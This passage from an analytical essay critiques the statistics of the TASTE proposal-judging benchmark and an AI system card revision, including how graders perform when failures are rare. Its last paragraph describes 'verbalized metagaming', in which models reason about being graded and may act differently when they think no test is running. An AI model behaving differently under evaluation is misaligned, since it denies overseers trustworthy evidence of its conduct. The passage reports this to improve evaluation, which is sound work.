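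Baig and colleagues measured the quality of the labels by comparing them with the marks of the two researchers in the other discussion pair, who had not talked to the person whose label it was. This is a better check than agreement within a pair. For proposals that answered the same question, they agreed as follows:

| Labeller's stated confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
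| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues credit the discussion stage, combined with the filter for strong confidence, with raising agreement from 53% to 68%. The table supports the filter better than the discussion. Repeating the claim that discussion helps is risky, because agreement across all labels fell slightly after it. Among confident labels, agreement rose by nine points, but with 76 comparisons before discussion and 65 after, the margin of error on that rise is about 16 points.

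The final benchmark includes only pairs where a researcher was strongly confident and had marked the two proposals at least two points apart. It also limits each proposal to ten pairs, since one would otherwise have appeared in 40 of 166. These restrictions left 92 pairs and raised the estimated human agreement to 77%. On the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had marked both proposals, it was 83%.

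The filtering is meant to test models on cases that have a defensible answer, but it makes the sample less representative. The figures of 60% and 77% describe the clearest cases. A laboratory that used a model to rank every proposal it received would mostly face pairs on which researchers agree with each other about half the time.

Even on the clear cases, the models were weak. In a balanced choice between two options, 60% accuracy means a J of 0.20 and an r² of 0.04, so 200 human labels combined with Fable 5's verdicts would be as informative as 208 human labels alone. A second human researcher with 77% accuracy would have an r² of 0.29, which is still below the 0.4 at which Arawjo considers a grader worthwhile.

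It is also unclear whether Fable 5 did better than guessing. Baig and colleagues report a margin of error of about ten points for each model, and the real margin is probably wider because the 92 pairs share only 50 proposals. The 19 models they tested scored between about 41% and 60%. If 19 models had guessed independently on 92 pairs, the lowest score would typically have been about 40% and the highest about 60%.

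Some evidence points the other way. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% with more time to reason, and from 46% to 58% when it marked one proposal at a time. It reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure comes from the same runs as the 60%, Fable 5 was right on only about four of the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question.

A result that far below half suggests contamination. The researchers and the models received the same rubric, with instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question. Yet the question drove 42% of the models' explanations on same-question pairs, compared with 5% on the others. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, accuracy on the 18 pairs rose by 17 points. Changing the order of the proposals also moved a model's stated probability by up to 25 points, so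 the team averaged over both orders. They left labelled examples out of the prompt because models used them to guess which techniques a particular researcher liked.

Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals and helped choose which ones the researchers would see, by grading several versions at a time and keeping the best. This selection removed some of the differences in quality that Opus 4.6 could detect, so models that grade similarly would find the remaining differences harder to judge. TASTE does not settle whether the models might do better on proposals written by people. Its labels could not be used to calibrate a judge for another author's proposals without a fresh check.

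The tested models have newer versions, but a model that is better in general isn't necessarily a better judge of proposals. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were at the frontier on general agentic benchmarks, yet Baig and colleagues found that both performed near chance on TASTE. The margins of error are too wide to rank the models.

### A system card that reports no failures

Developers publish system cards with new models to describe the models' capabilities and safety tests. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3 and revised its alignment section six days later. The revision identifies which alignment tests OpenAI built after training the model and adds a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

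Finding no failures doesn't prove that there are none, even if the grader is perfect, and an imperfect grader makes the evidence weaker. Suppose an automated grader finds no failures in 1,000 outputs. If it catches every failure, the true failure rate is probably below 0.3%. If it catches 70% of them, that limit rises to 0.43%, and if it catches only 10%, the limit is 3%. When failures are this rare, the figure to look for in a safety report is the share of real failures the grader catches, not its overall rate of agreement with human labels.

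Validating on a representative sample, as NAAIMES advises, is not enough when failures are rare. If one output in 1,000 is a failure, a random sample of 200 has only an 18% chance of containing any. Without failures in the sample, human labels could match the grader's on every output and still not show what it misses. The evaluator needs another way to get failures into the sample, such as labelling more of the outputs that look suspicious, with known selection probabilities, or planting known failures among the rest. Planting gives a firm detection rate, but only for the kinds of failure that somebody thought to plant.

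Collot and colleagues compared two safety judges at Meta using 83 known violations. With that sample size, the better judge's catch rate of 76% has a margin of error of about nine points. A safety report that gives only a catch rate omits the more important figure, the number of failures the rate was measured on.

OpenAI's revision also covers what it calls verbalized metagaming, in which a model reasons in its written chain of thought about how it will be graded or rewarded. Such a model may behave differently where it expects no grader. NAAIMES asks evaluators to report this reasoning next to the results, and adds that a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it. No number of human labels on the test outputs can show how the model behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested.
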